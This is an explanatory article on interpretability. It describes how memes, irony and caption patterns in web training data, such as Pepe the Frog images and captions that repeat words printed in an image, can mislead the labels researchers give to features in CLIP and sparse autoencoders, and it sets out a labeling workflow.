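# How internet memes and ironic images mislead the labels given to features in neural networks

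## What a feature label claims and how a meme can mislead it

A feature label is a short description of what one piece of a neural network's internal activity responds to or represents, such as "happiness", "legal clauses" or "deception". Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks, write labels because the activity itself consists only of long lists of numbers. They usually start from activating examples, which are texts or images on which the feature is active, and look for what the examples share. Often a language model does this and writes the label, which is called automated labeling or auto-interpretation.

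Examples from the web can mislead a labeler because many are memes, jokes or borrowed symbols, in which a picture often doesn't express the idea it seems to stand for. A grinning cartoon frog may accompany a complaint. If a feature responds to the frog, a labeler who looks at twenty grinning frogs may write "happiness", though the feature may have little to do with happiness. No published study appears to measure how often this happens, but related work on memes, irony and the labeling methods themselves gives reasons to expect it.

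### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The oldest candidate for a feature is the neuron, a single unit of the network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labeling methods, defines it for the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one column of the first matrix together with the non-linear function that follows it, and it produces one of the numbers that the second matrix multiplies. It fires, or is active, on an input when that number is positive.

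Single neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several kinds of input with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. For this reason, researchers now mostly use "feature" to mean a direction in the network's activity, which is a weighted combination of neurons that they treat as one thing the network represents. Some papers use the term "latent" instead.

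A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. Its input x is the vector of activity that the main model computes at one point, for one fragment of text or one patch of an image. Two equations describe it:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper equation, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f with one entry per feature, and the function ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. For feature i, this gives fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ is the i-th row of W_enc and bᵢ is the i-th entry of b_enc. The lower equation, the decoder, uses the features to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each feature has its own direction dᵢ, a column of W_dec, and x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ. Training pushes x̂ toward x and penalizes activity in f, commonly by minimizing ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where λ sets the weight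 of the penalty, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active on any one input.

A feature is active when fᵢ is above zero, and the value of fᵢ is its strength. If bᵢ is −1.5, an image with wᵢ·x = 2.3 gives the feature a value of 0.8. An image with wᵢ·x = 1.1 gives −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive. Labelers often look only at the images that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that reaches 9 on those images may have a value of 0.8 on thousands of others that they never looked at.

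That training objective does not refer to words, ideas or attitudes. A label is a hypothesis that somebody adds afterwards, usually only about the encoder, meaning which inputs make fᵢ positive. It usually does not cover what the model does when a researcher adds dᵢ to its activity, which is called steering, so Feldhus and Kopf list input-based and output-based evaluations of labels separately. An SAE also does not guarantee clean features. The same survey records negative results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept chosen in advance.

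### Three readings of one label

The label "happiness" on a feature in an image model could be read in three ways. On the icon reading, the feature is active when a picture contains a certain icon, meaning any recognizable visible form, such as a cartoon frog, a hat or a pose. On the concept reading, it is active whenever a picture shows or names happiness, by whatever means. On the sincerity reading, it is active when somebody is really expressing happiness. The difference is easy to overlook with a cheerful label, but it matters a good deal with "deception" or "hatred", because a reader may take the label to mean that someone is deceiving or hating.

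Someone might paste a grinning frog and the words "feels good man" onto a photograph of a flooded kitchen. The frog's face and the literal meaning of the words both convey happiness, but nobody is happy. A feature that responds to the frog icon and a feature that responds to the concept of happiness would both be active on this image, while a feature that responds to sincere expressions of happiness would not. Small changes to the image would distinguish the icon feature from the concept feature.

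| Image | Icon reading predicts | Concept reading predicts | Sincerity reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinning frog and "feels good man" over a flooded kitchen | active | active | inactive |
| The same frog with a blank expression and no text | active | inactive | inactive |
| Photograph of a family laughing, which the family posted as the best day of its year | inactive | active | active |
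| Grinning frog and "feels good man" over an exam result that delights the person posting it | active | active | active |

A labeler cannot tell the readings apart using only examples that resemble the exam picture, however many there are, because every reading predicts that the feature will be active on them.

The sincerity reading requires the most from the network, and an image alone may not contain the information the network needs. The owner of the flooded kitchen could, in principle, be pleased about the flood because they wanted to get rid of the floor.

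### Memes, templates and new settings

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976, from the Greek *mimema*, something imitated. He meant any small unit of culture that people pass on by copying, such as a melody, a catchphrase or the idea of God. In *Memes in a Digital World*, the communication scholar Limor Shifman (2013) defines an internet meme as a group of items that users make with awareness of one another, and that they circulate, imitate and alter. The pictures or videos in a meme can therefore be alike in one respect and differ in the rest.

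Shifman describes memes by their content, form and stance. Content is the ideas and ideology that an item conveys. Form is what the senses take in, including layout and genre, so an icon belongs to form. Stance is how the maker stands toward the text, its audience and other possible speakers. It covers who gets to take part, the tone or "keying" (serious, mocking, ironic), and what the communication is for. In the discussion of labels below, "stance" has a narrower meaning, close to Shifman's keying. It refers to the attitude with which someone uses an icon or a sentence, whether sincere, ironic, mocking or merely reporting.

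Shifman's main case is "Leave Britney Alone", a 2007 video in which the blogger Chris Crocker tearfully defends the singer Britney Spears against her critics. She examined the 20 most viewed YouTube videos in which people imitated Crocker, all with more than 100,000 views. Virtually all of them kept the form, a single shot of one person in front of a white cloth, along with stock phrases such as "leave X alone". Speakers repeated Crocker's words in only two. Almost all the imitations changed the tone from serious to ironic, so they resembled each other more than they resembled the original. This is one scholar's reading of a small sample chosen for popularity, and it can't be used to estimate how common the pattern is among memes in general. The pattern is still a problem for labels, because a feature that responded to the look of the original would presumably respond to the parodies too,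 and the label "distress" would fit the original but almost none of the parodies.

Image memes often have a more rigid structure. A meme template is a base image that many people reuse with new text or small changes. *Social Meme-ing* (Zhou, Jurgens and Bamman, 2023) calls the added text the fill. In one famous template, the rapper Drake waves away one fill and welcomes another, so the template expresses a preference between any two fills. Other templates look nothing like this one but also express a preference between two fills.

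Zhou and her or his coauthors' question was whether a computer could group templates by the job they do.

 27.9 million images from Reddit supplied the material. One method used text alone: a language model learned which fills go with which template. Another used CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2021 and trained to match web images with their captions, after further training to match meme images with their fills. Human judges then looked at pairs of templates from the same group and decided whether the two did the same job and whether they looked alike. With p_s as the share of pairs that did the same job and p_v as the share that looked alike, the adjusted score is

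(p_s − p_v) / (1 − p_v)

and a negative value means that likeness of appearance was more common than likeness of function. The text-only method scored 0.44 and CLIP scored −0.09. CLIP's groups were far from useless, since 65% of its pairs did share a function, against 78% for text alone. Still, even after training that rewarded attention to what memes are for, Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP's groups leaned toward looks. They measured CLIP's representation of whole images. That single features inside CLIP lean the same way is a plausible inference, and their experiment does not test it.

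People can also recontextualize an existing image or symbol, which means putting it in a new setting that changes what it conveys. In November 2011 a campus police officer, John Pike, pepper-sprayed a row of seated student protesters at the University of California, Davis, and internet users pasted his figure into hundreds of other scenes. In the political versions that Shifman describes, Pike sprays the US Constitution or the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the criticism of the police is plain. In others he sprays Snoopy or Marilyn Monroe, and the tone is mostly amusement. In one he sprays Rebecca Black, a teenage singer who was widely mocked online, and the picture comes close to supporting him. "Police brutality" would be a fair label for a feature that responded only to the political versions, but it would be a guess about the figure's usual meaning if the feature responded to Pike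 in any scene.

### Irony, and the difference between using and mentioning

In verbal irony, speakers distance themselves from the literal meaning of their words, usually with some mockery. Sarcasm is a harsher irony aimed at a person or thing, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. An older theory held that an ironic speaker means the opposite of the literal meaning. Two newer accounts have largely replaced it in the debate.

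*Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) explains irony with a distinction from the philosophy of language. To use an expression is to refer with it to something in the world, and to mention it is to refer to the expression itself. *Echoic Use*, a reference entry on their theory, gives the example of the word "bank", which a speaker can use to say where a man called Ian went or mention to talk about the word. On their account, an ironic speaker mentions a thought or remark that belongs to someone else, or to people in general, by echoing it and showing an attitude toward it. "Feels good man" over the flooded kitchen echoes a contented thought that the scene clearly doesn't justify.

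The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig replied with *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). They argued that an ironist pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to see through the act. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some scholars regard the two accounts as indistinguishable and that others have built hybrids of them. Unlike the older theory of opposite meanings, the echoic account predicts that irony needs something earlier to echo. A reading experiment tested this by including or omitting such an earlier remark, and its results favored the echoic account.

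A labeler does not have to choose between the echo and pretense accounts of irony. Under both, the literal content is fully present in the ironic item, because the speaker needs something to echo or to pretend. This helps explain why a label that names the literal content can look so convincing beside a page of activating examples. The irony lies in how the item's maker and audience relate to it, and much of that can be outside the image.

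Symbols can also be used or mentioned. A party member who wears the party's badge uses it, while a newspaper that prints a photograph of the badge above an article about the party mentions it. The badge looks the same either way, so a feature that responds to badges would be active in both cases.

### Pepe the Frog

Pepe the Frog has been through most of these changes in public. The artist Matt Furie introduced him in 2005 in the comic *Boy's Club*, as a laid-back character who says "feels good man". Users of forums such as 4chan and Reddit made the frog a reaction image, a picture that people post to show a feeling, and drew sad, smug and angry versions. Chatham House's *The evolution of the Pepe the Frog meme* (2023) dates the first politicized versions to 2014 and 2015. They came notably from the emerging "alt-right", a far-right movement in the United States, and went against Furie's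 wishes. Late in 2015 Donald Trump retweeted a caricature of himself as Pepe. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that opposes antisemitism, added the meme to its database of hate symbols in 2016, and that autumn it joined Furie in a campaign to reclaim the character. In 2019 pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong adopted the frog as a mascot. For *The Pepe the Frog Image-Meme in Hong Kong*, Jacobs, Cheung and colleagues (2022) studied 14 threads and 432 images from the protest forum LIHKG. They concluded that its users knew the right-wing versions well and deliberately made their own, although some accounts had described the protesters as mostly unaware of the frog's American associations. One recurring image on the forum was a photograph of a woman holding up a Pepe poster.

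ADL's database entry *Pepe the Frog* describes most uses of the meme as non-bigoted, both originally and since, and advises readers to judge each one only in context, but it gives no count. News coverage shows Pepe differently. *From Internet Meme to the Mainstream* (Sun, Pendyala and colleagues, 2025), a University of Wisconsin–Madison study, examined 4,707 articles and 6,384 images featuring Pepe from 2015 to 2023. It combined LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text as input, with statistical topic modeling and a close reading of the pictures. Pepe appeared more frequently over time, often without any explanation of its hateful connotations. After the frog became political, the images increasingly tied it to the alt-right and its candidates, especially Trump. Appearances spiked in 2023 when a Pepe cryptocurrency launched.

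These findings and the ADL describe different collections, so they do not contradict each other. Journalists write about Pepe when the frog is in politics or suddenly worth money, not when somebody posts it to say "I'm tired". Neither source examined a neural network, but together they support a fairly direct inference about labels. The same feature, responding only to Pepe, could get different labels depending on where its activating examples came from. Examples from a news archive would suggest "far-right politics", examples from a general meme forum would suggest a mood, and examples from LIHKG would suggest "democracy protest".

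A joking tone does not reveal the maker's stance either. In *Weaponizing Memes*, Peters and Allan argue that people have used variations of Pepe to make hateful ideas about who belongs seem normal, ostensibly as humor, parody or satire. The makers of these variations may well mean the hateful message, and a labeler with only the image will sometimes be unable to tell.

### Confounders and the order of work

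A confounder is something that occurs together with the labeled concept and could explain the feature's activity instead. For example, if sixteen of the twenty images that most strongly activate a feature show Pepe beside far-right slogans, "white supremacy" is a reasonable first label, and the frog is a confounder for it. Only images that contain the frog or the ideology, but not both, can help distinguish the two explanations. Images of the frog without the ideology should be easy to find, based on the ADL's account. If the feature is active on the Hong Kong poster and inactive on a photograph of a far-right rally with no frogs in it, the label should be "Pepe the Frog".

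Real results will often be less clean. A feature might reach 9 on the combination, 6 on the frog alone and 2 on the slogans alone, in which case the labeler has to mention both and state which has the stronger effect. Flat green color, cartoon outlines or heavy white caption lettering may also confound the results. Few labelers would think to check for some associations. For example, a direction in CLIP associated with "Russia" responds to Pepe.

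Someone who has to label a feature of this kind can work in the following order, which puts the cheap steps first:

1. Inspect the data. Find out what kind of images and captions the model learned from, and which collection the activating examples come from. As Feldhus and Kopf point out, the concepts in a dataset limit what any description based on it can name.
2. Read the examples, including images on which the feature is only weakly active and similar images on which it is inactive.
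3. Write the label. If an icon is all that the examples share, name the icon, and leave attitudes out until there is evidence for them.
4. Score the label by having a person or a model predict from it where the feature is active. This weeds out labels that are wrong everywhere. It is weak against confounders, because on a news archive "Pepe the Frog" and "far-right politics" could predict many of the same images and earn similar scores.
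5. Test the label on a matched contrast set, a group of images that keeps the icon fixed and varies the stance, or the reverse.
6. Intervene. Strengthen or suppress the feature and see how the model's output changes, since a feature can respond reliably to a frog and still make no difference to what the model goes on to do.

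## What web data teaches a model about a meme image

CLIP learns from images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. That text is the only guide in the pair to what the picture is about, so whatever people regularly write beside a meme can influence what the model's image features respond to. A feature for a cartoon frog may reflect jokes, slogans and search keywords as well as the frog's shape.

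### How a caption pulls on an image

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector x and the other turns a caption into a vector t. The similarity sim(x, t) is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training takes a batch of pairs and computes a loss for each image i:

L = −log[exp(sim(x_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(x_i, t_j)/τ)]

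The sum covers every caption in the batch, and τ is a small positive number that controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction inside the brackets, p_i, is the share of the total that goes to the image's own caption. The loss is zero when that share is 1. CLIP also uses the same kind of loss to match each caption with its image.

Suppose a batch has three captions, whose similarities to an image are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and τ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7. If the first caption is the image's own, p_i is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. If the third caption is the image's own, p_i is 0.08 and the loss is 2.55.

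Training changes the image encoder so as to reduce this loss. Leaving aside the step that keeps vectors at length 1, it moves x_i in the direction

(t_i − Σ_j p_j t_j)/τ

where p_j is the share that goes to caption j. This pulls the image toward its own caption with a weight of 1 − p_i and pushes it away from each of the others with a weight of p_j. A badly fitting caption therefore pulls harder than a good one: the weight is 0.92 for the third caption above and 0.43 for the first.

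The same calculation applies to the grinning frog and the words "feels good man" over a flooded kitchen, whatever the caption is doing:

- **The caption jokes.** Somebody posts the image with "my landlord says it's fine". The loss pulls the image toward complaints about housing. If only one page does this, the effect on other frog pictures is probably small. If thousands of frog pictures come with complaints, the frog itself becomes a useful clue that a complaint is coming.
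- **The caption quotes the picture.** The caption is "feels good man". The encoder can lower the loss by recognizing the letters, and neither the frog nor the water is needed.
- **The caption contradicts the picture.** The caption is "worst morning of my life". The loss pulls the image toward words for misery, despite the grin. After many such pairs a grinning frog could predict misery, which might look like an understanding of irony. It would be an association between an icon and some words, and a sincerely happy frog could trigger it too.

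A model can learn a meme's stance, such as sarcasm, but the loss rewards this only to the extent that captions vary with stance. Some captions state the stance, as in "sarcastic frog meme." When a batch contains two frog memes, representing more than the frog also helps the encoder match each image to its caption.

*MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP is trained to represent an image and its text similarly, while memes often set the two against each other to create irony. Its classifier, which classifies whole memes, therefore leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and adds a separate layer for each, so that it can treat the picture and the words differently. The text in question is the words printed in the meme. A web caption is separate text, which can agree with the picture, with the printed words or with neither.

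### A template with two kinds of caption

The numbers in this example are invented. One template appears online with joke captions 70% of the time and political captions 30% of the time. All the joke captions have the text vector (1, 0), and all the political ones have (0, 1). Counting only the attraction term, and letting every caption pull equally hard, the average pull on the image is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

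This vector has length √0.58, or about 0.76, so at unit length it becomes (0.92, 0.39). Its similarity is 0.92 to a joke caption and 0.39 to a political one. A labeler who compared this direction with a list of candidate words would find that "joke" fits very well, and might stop there.

The direction mixes both uses and doesn't show the caption writers' stance. Half of the political captions might come from a party's supporters and half from people who repeat its slogans to mock it. If the two groups use the same words, their captions have the same text vector, and the image ends up at (0.92, 0.39), as it would if everyone were sincere.

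Adding the repulsion term can change the balance between jokes and politics. Joke captions accompany all sorts of memes, so they do little to distinguish this template from others in the batch. If the weighted average of the captions in the batch is (0.5, 0.05), the next training step moves the image along (0.7, 0.3) − (0.5, 0.05) = (0.2, 0.25), which is more toward politics than jokes. A minority use can therefore affect the image more than its share of the captions suggests.

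Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, and an SAE trained on one might split the mixture into separate features for the template, jokes and politics. The example shows only why a labeler can't assume that it will.

### Where the captions come from

OpenAI collected about 400 million image-text pairs for the original CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The average is 800 pairs per query, so a phrase popular in memes could have supplied 25 times the average. OpenAI did not release the data, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

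Most later reproductions use open collections. The best known is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links and captions from the nonprofit LAION. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) explains that these captions are alt text, the short text that web authors attach to images to describe them. Many are closer to keywords than to descriptions. For example, *LAION-5B* (2022) shows a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset that returned an image captioned "sun snow dog".

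Captions of this kind can convey little of an image's irony. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that short captions dominate CLIP's training data, and that the resulting models respond mainly to salient objects and to the first words of a text. A large green frog is salient, but the water on the kitchen floor, which the irony depends on, may not be. Training on such captions probably favors features for the frog over features for the clash between the frog and the floor, but nobody appears to have tested this on memes.

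### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Captions quote text in their images often enough to have a measurable effect on CLIP. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and found text in 54.60% of them. They also calculated what share of each caption's words appeared in the image. For the caption "feels good man frog meme" and an image containing "feels good man", the share is three fifths. Over the whole collection, the share was about 15% for exact matches and about 30% with fuzzy matching, which allows for misread letters. A third of all image-caption pairs had a "parrot caption", their term for one that repeats at least one word from the image.

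They also tested how much these words affect OpenAI's CLIP. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions. When the researchers painted over the text, the average fell to 0.297. When they painted over areas of similar shape in random places, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from removing the words.

LAION used the same CLIP model to build its collection, discarding pairs with a similarity below 0.28, which would have favored parrot captions. CC12M, a smaller collection filtered by rules rather than by CLIP, has text in 37% of its images, and 6% of its caption words exactly match that text. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the CLIP filter may not explain the whole gap.

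To find out whether parrot captions cause CLIP to rely on text, Lin and colleagues trained new models on different subsets of LAION-2B. They kept the training settings the same and tested the models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs of objects, without further training. These are the results for one of the two architectures they used:

| Training images | Number of pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
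|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 12 million | 31.4% |
| No text in the image | 12 million | 37.0% |
| Text in every image | 12 million | 12.9% |
| Random selection | 3 million | 13.1% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 3 million | 13.2% |
| Text in every image, including every word of the caption | 3 million | 1.3% |

The smaller subsets are the most informative. Models trained on images whose captions ignored the text in them were about as accurate as models trained on a random selection. When the captions consisted entirely of words in the images, the model learned almost nothing about objects. The models trained only on images with text were also the best at matching plain printed words to their captions. These results are good evidence that captions shape what an image encoder responds to, because they come from training experiments rather than correlations in existing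 models alone.

A feature labeled "happiness" might therefore respond to the printed words "feels good" and to very little else in the picture. This sensitivity to text also makes CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word changes how the model classifies an object. When Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP to match memes with their fills, they paired each fill with a different meme from the same template, because the model could otherwise have matched a fill to its own meme by recognizing the words.

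Lin and colleagues removed every image in which their software found text. After further filtering, they had about 107 million image-text pairs. A model trained on these gave printed words a similarity of only 0.163 to the matching text, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its average score on 38 tests was 0.443, compared with 0.525 for OpenAI's model, which had almost four times as much data. Removing all images with text is a rather blunt remedy for misleading memes, because it also removes nearly every meme that has words on it.

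Images with text remain common in newer data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found text in 50.3% of two billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's training data. They trained vision models on the images without captions, then froze each one and trained a language model to answer questions using its output. On questions about charts and text in images, the version trained on all the images scored 26.8. Training only on images that contained text raised the score to 33.2, and training only on charts, tables and documents raised it to 40.4. A CLIP model of the same size scored 36.1. So a model can become sensitive to writing through parrot captions, but also from images of text without any captions.

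Other researchers have changed the captions or the trained model. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* recaptions 19 million images in a fixed structure. For a meme, a new caption might describe the frog, the words and the water correctly but leave out the joke. This would reduce one source of confusion without teaching the model anything about irony. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) is one of several attempts to find and suppress the parts of a trained CLIP model that respond to text in images.

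### Captions that do not fit

An ironic caption can look like a mistake, and there is evidence about what CLIP does with mistakes. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how far a model memorizes individual pairs. They trained one model, f, with a given pair in its data and another, g, without it. For each model they computed an alignment score, which is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus the image's average similarity to unrelated captions, minus the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. Their measure of memorization is

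CLIPMem = alignment in f − alignment in g

A high score means the model's match between the image and caption depends on having trained on that exact pair, while a score near zero means it would have matched them about equally well without that training.

Wang and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions by paid annotators. They took 5,000 pairs that only f was trained on and shuffled the captions of 500, so a photograph of a dog might get the caption for a bus. The shuffled pairs had an average score of 0.586, and the other 4,500 averaged 0.440. The average was 0.438 in a model trained without any shuffling, so the wrong captions barely affected the scores of the other pairs.

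This suggests that a one-off joke beside a picture is likely to affect how the model handles that pair, and less likely to change a general feature. CLIP may not memorize ironic captions in the same way, though. Wang and colleagues shuffled captions at random, which leaves no pattern to learn. Irony in memes often follows a pattern, because people use the same template for the same sort of complaint thousands of times. A model can learn that pattern like any other, which would make memorizing each pair less necessary. The experiment included no memes and didn't test whether CLIP can distinguish a wrong caption from an ironic one.

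Wang and colleagues also found that the text encoder memorized more than the image encoder, so some of the effect of odd captions may never reach the image features that a labeler studies. Removing the most memorized pairs and retraining improved accuracy on ImageNet at first. With COCO, the advantage disappeared somewhere between 400 and 800 removed pairs, after which removing memorized pairs hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. They suspect that wrong captions do harm while unusual but correct examples help. Ironic captions could belong to either group. A developer who filters out pairs with high memorization scores might unknowingly remove many of them, and the effect on meme features would be hard to predict.

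### What meme collections contain

Labelers who want to know how people use an icon often turn to a ready-made collection of memes, which is much easier to search than billions of web pages. But each collection reflects its compilers' choices. The CM50 dataset has 33,172 memes from only 50 templates, more than 600 for each. It can show how much one template varies, but it leaves out most of meme culture. Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *A Template Is All You Meme*, collected 5,220 templates and 49,531 examples from Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia that its users write.

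Some meme datasets contain many images that aren't memes in the sense of something people copy and alter. Hazman, McKeever and Griffith (2024), in *What Makes a Meme a Meme?*, took 200 random images from each of seven popular meme datasets. They searched the web for a different meme that shared an element with each image, such as a background, character or phrase. For 50.4% of the images they found none. The proportion ranged from 23% to 84% across the datasets, and each dataset's figure has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. The highest was for the Hateful Memes dataset, whose makers at Facebook built synthetic memes for a classification challenge.

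The result depends partly on how "meme" is defined. A photograph with an original joke written on it fails this test even if the joke is ironic, and so does a meme if the search engine can't find related images. *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity* (2025) reports that 96 of 100 random images from Reddit's r/memes forum were judged to be memes in a manual check. A labeler should therefore check a sample before treating a "meme dataset" as evidence of how people reuse an icon.

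Hazman and colleagues also describe two nearly identical templates with different uses. Socially Awkward Penguin accompanies stories of embarrassment, and Socially Awesome Penguin, in which the penguin faces the other way and the background is a different color, accompanies stories of charm. If a collection has only the first template, "embarrassment" will look like an excellent label for a feature that responds to the penguin.

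The attitudes in a meme collection also depend on where the memes came from. In *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (2025), 92.1% of the 76 climate memes from r/memes came from people who were convinced of climate change, and 1.3% came from skeptics. A labeler who used only that forum would see almost no skeptical uses of any icon. PrideMM, the collection that Shah and colleagues made for their classifier, is more evenly divided. Of its 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, 37.7% support the movement, 33.5% oppose it and 28.8% are neutral. "Stance" in both datasets means a position on an issue, not irony or sincerity, but labels face a similar problem, since a rainbow flag in a PrideMM image would be poor evidence of support.

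*SemEval-2020 Task 8* (2020) reports that most of the 9,871 memes in its collection are sarcastic. The memes came from Google Images searches using 52 popular categories, such as "Trump" and "Minions", so the proportion applies to memes people can find under famous names and is weak evidence about the web as a whole.

### How common memes are in training data

There appears to be no published estimate of what share of the images in LAION-5B, DataComp (a more recent open collection for training CLIP models) or newer collections are memes. *LAION-5B* divides the data by language into 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. Each pair comes with its link, caption, image size and similarity score, but no field identifies memes.

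The available figures can't fill this gap. *Mapping Visual Themes among Authentic and Coordinated Memes* (2022) used an automatic classifier and counted as memes about 40% of the images from Twitter accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation. There is no reason to think the web in general resembles those accounts. The 54.60% of LAION-2B images that contain text can't fill the gap either, because Lin and colleagues found posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides among them.

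It would not be hard to estimate roughly what share of LAION-2B is memes by applying the search method of Hazman and colleagues to 2,000 random images from the dataset. If 20 were memes, the share would be 1%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. Even 1% of LAION-2B would be about 20 million images.

For a particular label, the share of memes among images that contain the icon matters more than their share of the whole dataset. Memes could be a tiny part of the data and still supply nearly every picture of Pepe the Frog. Ordinary photographs of a hat or a common hand gesture probably far outnumber memes that contain one, so a feature is more likely to reflect the ordinary use.

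### Checking the data behind a feature

A labeler first needs to know which data the model learned from and whether anyone can still inspect it. The training data for OpenAI's CLIP can't be inspected, so the labeler has to use an open collection as a stand-in and say so. Other models were trained on LAION-5B, but LAION withdrew the original list in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to illegal material. It later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Links also stop working. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports that only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest DataComp set could be downloaded. The missing tenth may contain a disproportionate share of memes, since they are often posted on forums and hosting sites that delete old posts.

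The next step is to collect pairs that contain the icon, including ones that do not activate the feature strongly. Searching the captions for "Pepe" misses every image whose caption doesn't name him, but an image-similarity search finds some of those. The labeler can then read a few hundred captions and count how many name the icon, repeat words from the picture, make a joke, mention politics or state an attitude. Text-recognition software can count the repeated words, using the same calculation as Lin and colleagues.

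It also helps to group the images by template before counting anything. Twenty copies of one template with small changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Exact duplicates are also common, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Bates and colleagues match memes to templates by finding the nearest template in CLIP's representation. This is quick, but somebody has to check the matches, because they judged 49.9% of even the 500 closest matches in MAMI, a dataset for detecting misogyny, to be unrelated to the template. A match to the right icon can still leave the poster's attitude unclear. One of their matches for Pepe was a happy frog inhaling gasoline, which they interpret as meaning that only death can make the poster happy.

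When an image matches no known template, Hazman and colleagues spend a few minutes searching for other memes that share an element with it. They search for the whole image first, then the image without its text, then each panel or pasted figure, and finally the words alone. One different meme that shares an element is enough to show reuse. If they find only identical copies, the image is probably just popular, and its caption is more likely to be about that particular picture.

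Suppose a labeler does all this for 200 frog images from 60 templates and finds that 120 captions name the frog or repeat its words, 50 express a mood, and 30 mention politics. "Pepe the Frog" would be a sensible working label. Before using "happiness" instead, the labeler would need to count how many of the 50 mood captions are happy.

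## Reading the images that activate a feature

After checking the training data, a labeler has to choose which activating images to look at. If people know an icon mainly from memes, the few images that activate the feature most strongly may all be copies of one joke.

### The strongest images and the rest

Researchers still commonly look only at the images that activate a feature most. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) took the ten images that most activated each feature they studied in SAEs for vision models. They had a language model write a label from descriptions of five of these images, then tested the label on the other five and on five random images. An image that activated the feature moderately could be included only if it happened to be among the random ones.

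In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that older methods similarly matched single neurons to concepts using only the top 0.5% of activity. They instead divided each neuron's activity into several ranges and labeled each range separately. Moving the threshold changed the kinds of labels they got.

Many of the images that activate a feature most strongly can be copies of one meme template. The feature's value depends on wᵢ·x, and the copies produce nearly the same x, so they get nearly the same value. If one copy is among the strongest images, many others will be too. This seems most likely for an icon like Pepe the Frog, because the feature's direction would have adapted to memes of him, and less likely for a hat or a hand gesture. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

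Here is an invented feature that is active on 10,000 images:

| Strength | Number of images | What most of them show | Share that show Pepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 200 | Copies of one grinning template | 100% |
| 3 to 7 | 1,800 | Pepe in other moods, on posters and on merchandise | 90% |
| 0 to 3 | 8,000 | Other green cartoon characters | 10% |

A labeler who looks at the top twenty images sees a grin in every one and may label the feature "happiness". A random sample of twenty active images will include about sixteen from the weakest group, which may lead the labeler to write "green cartoons". Taking seven images from each group makes it much easier to notice that Pepe becomes more common as the feature gets stronger, and that the grin dominates only among the very strongest activations.

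Equal samples from each group have a drawback, because they overstate how common the strong images are. To estimate what share of all active images show Pepe, the labeler has to weight each group by its size:

share = Σ_b (n_b / N) s_b

Here n_b is the number of images in group b, N is the number of active images, and s_b is the share of group b that shows Pepe. The result is 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 26%. So about three quarters of the images that activate this feature do not show Pepe, although all of the top 200 do.

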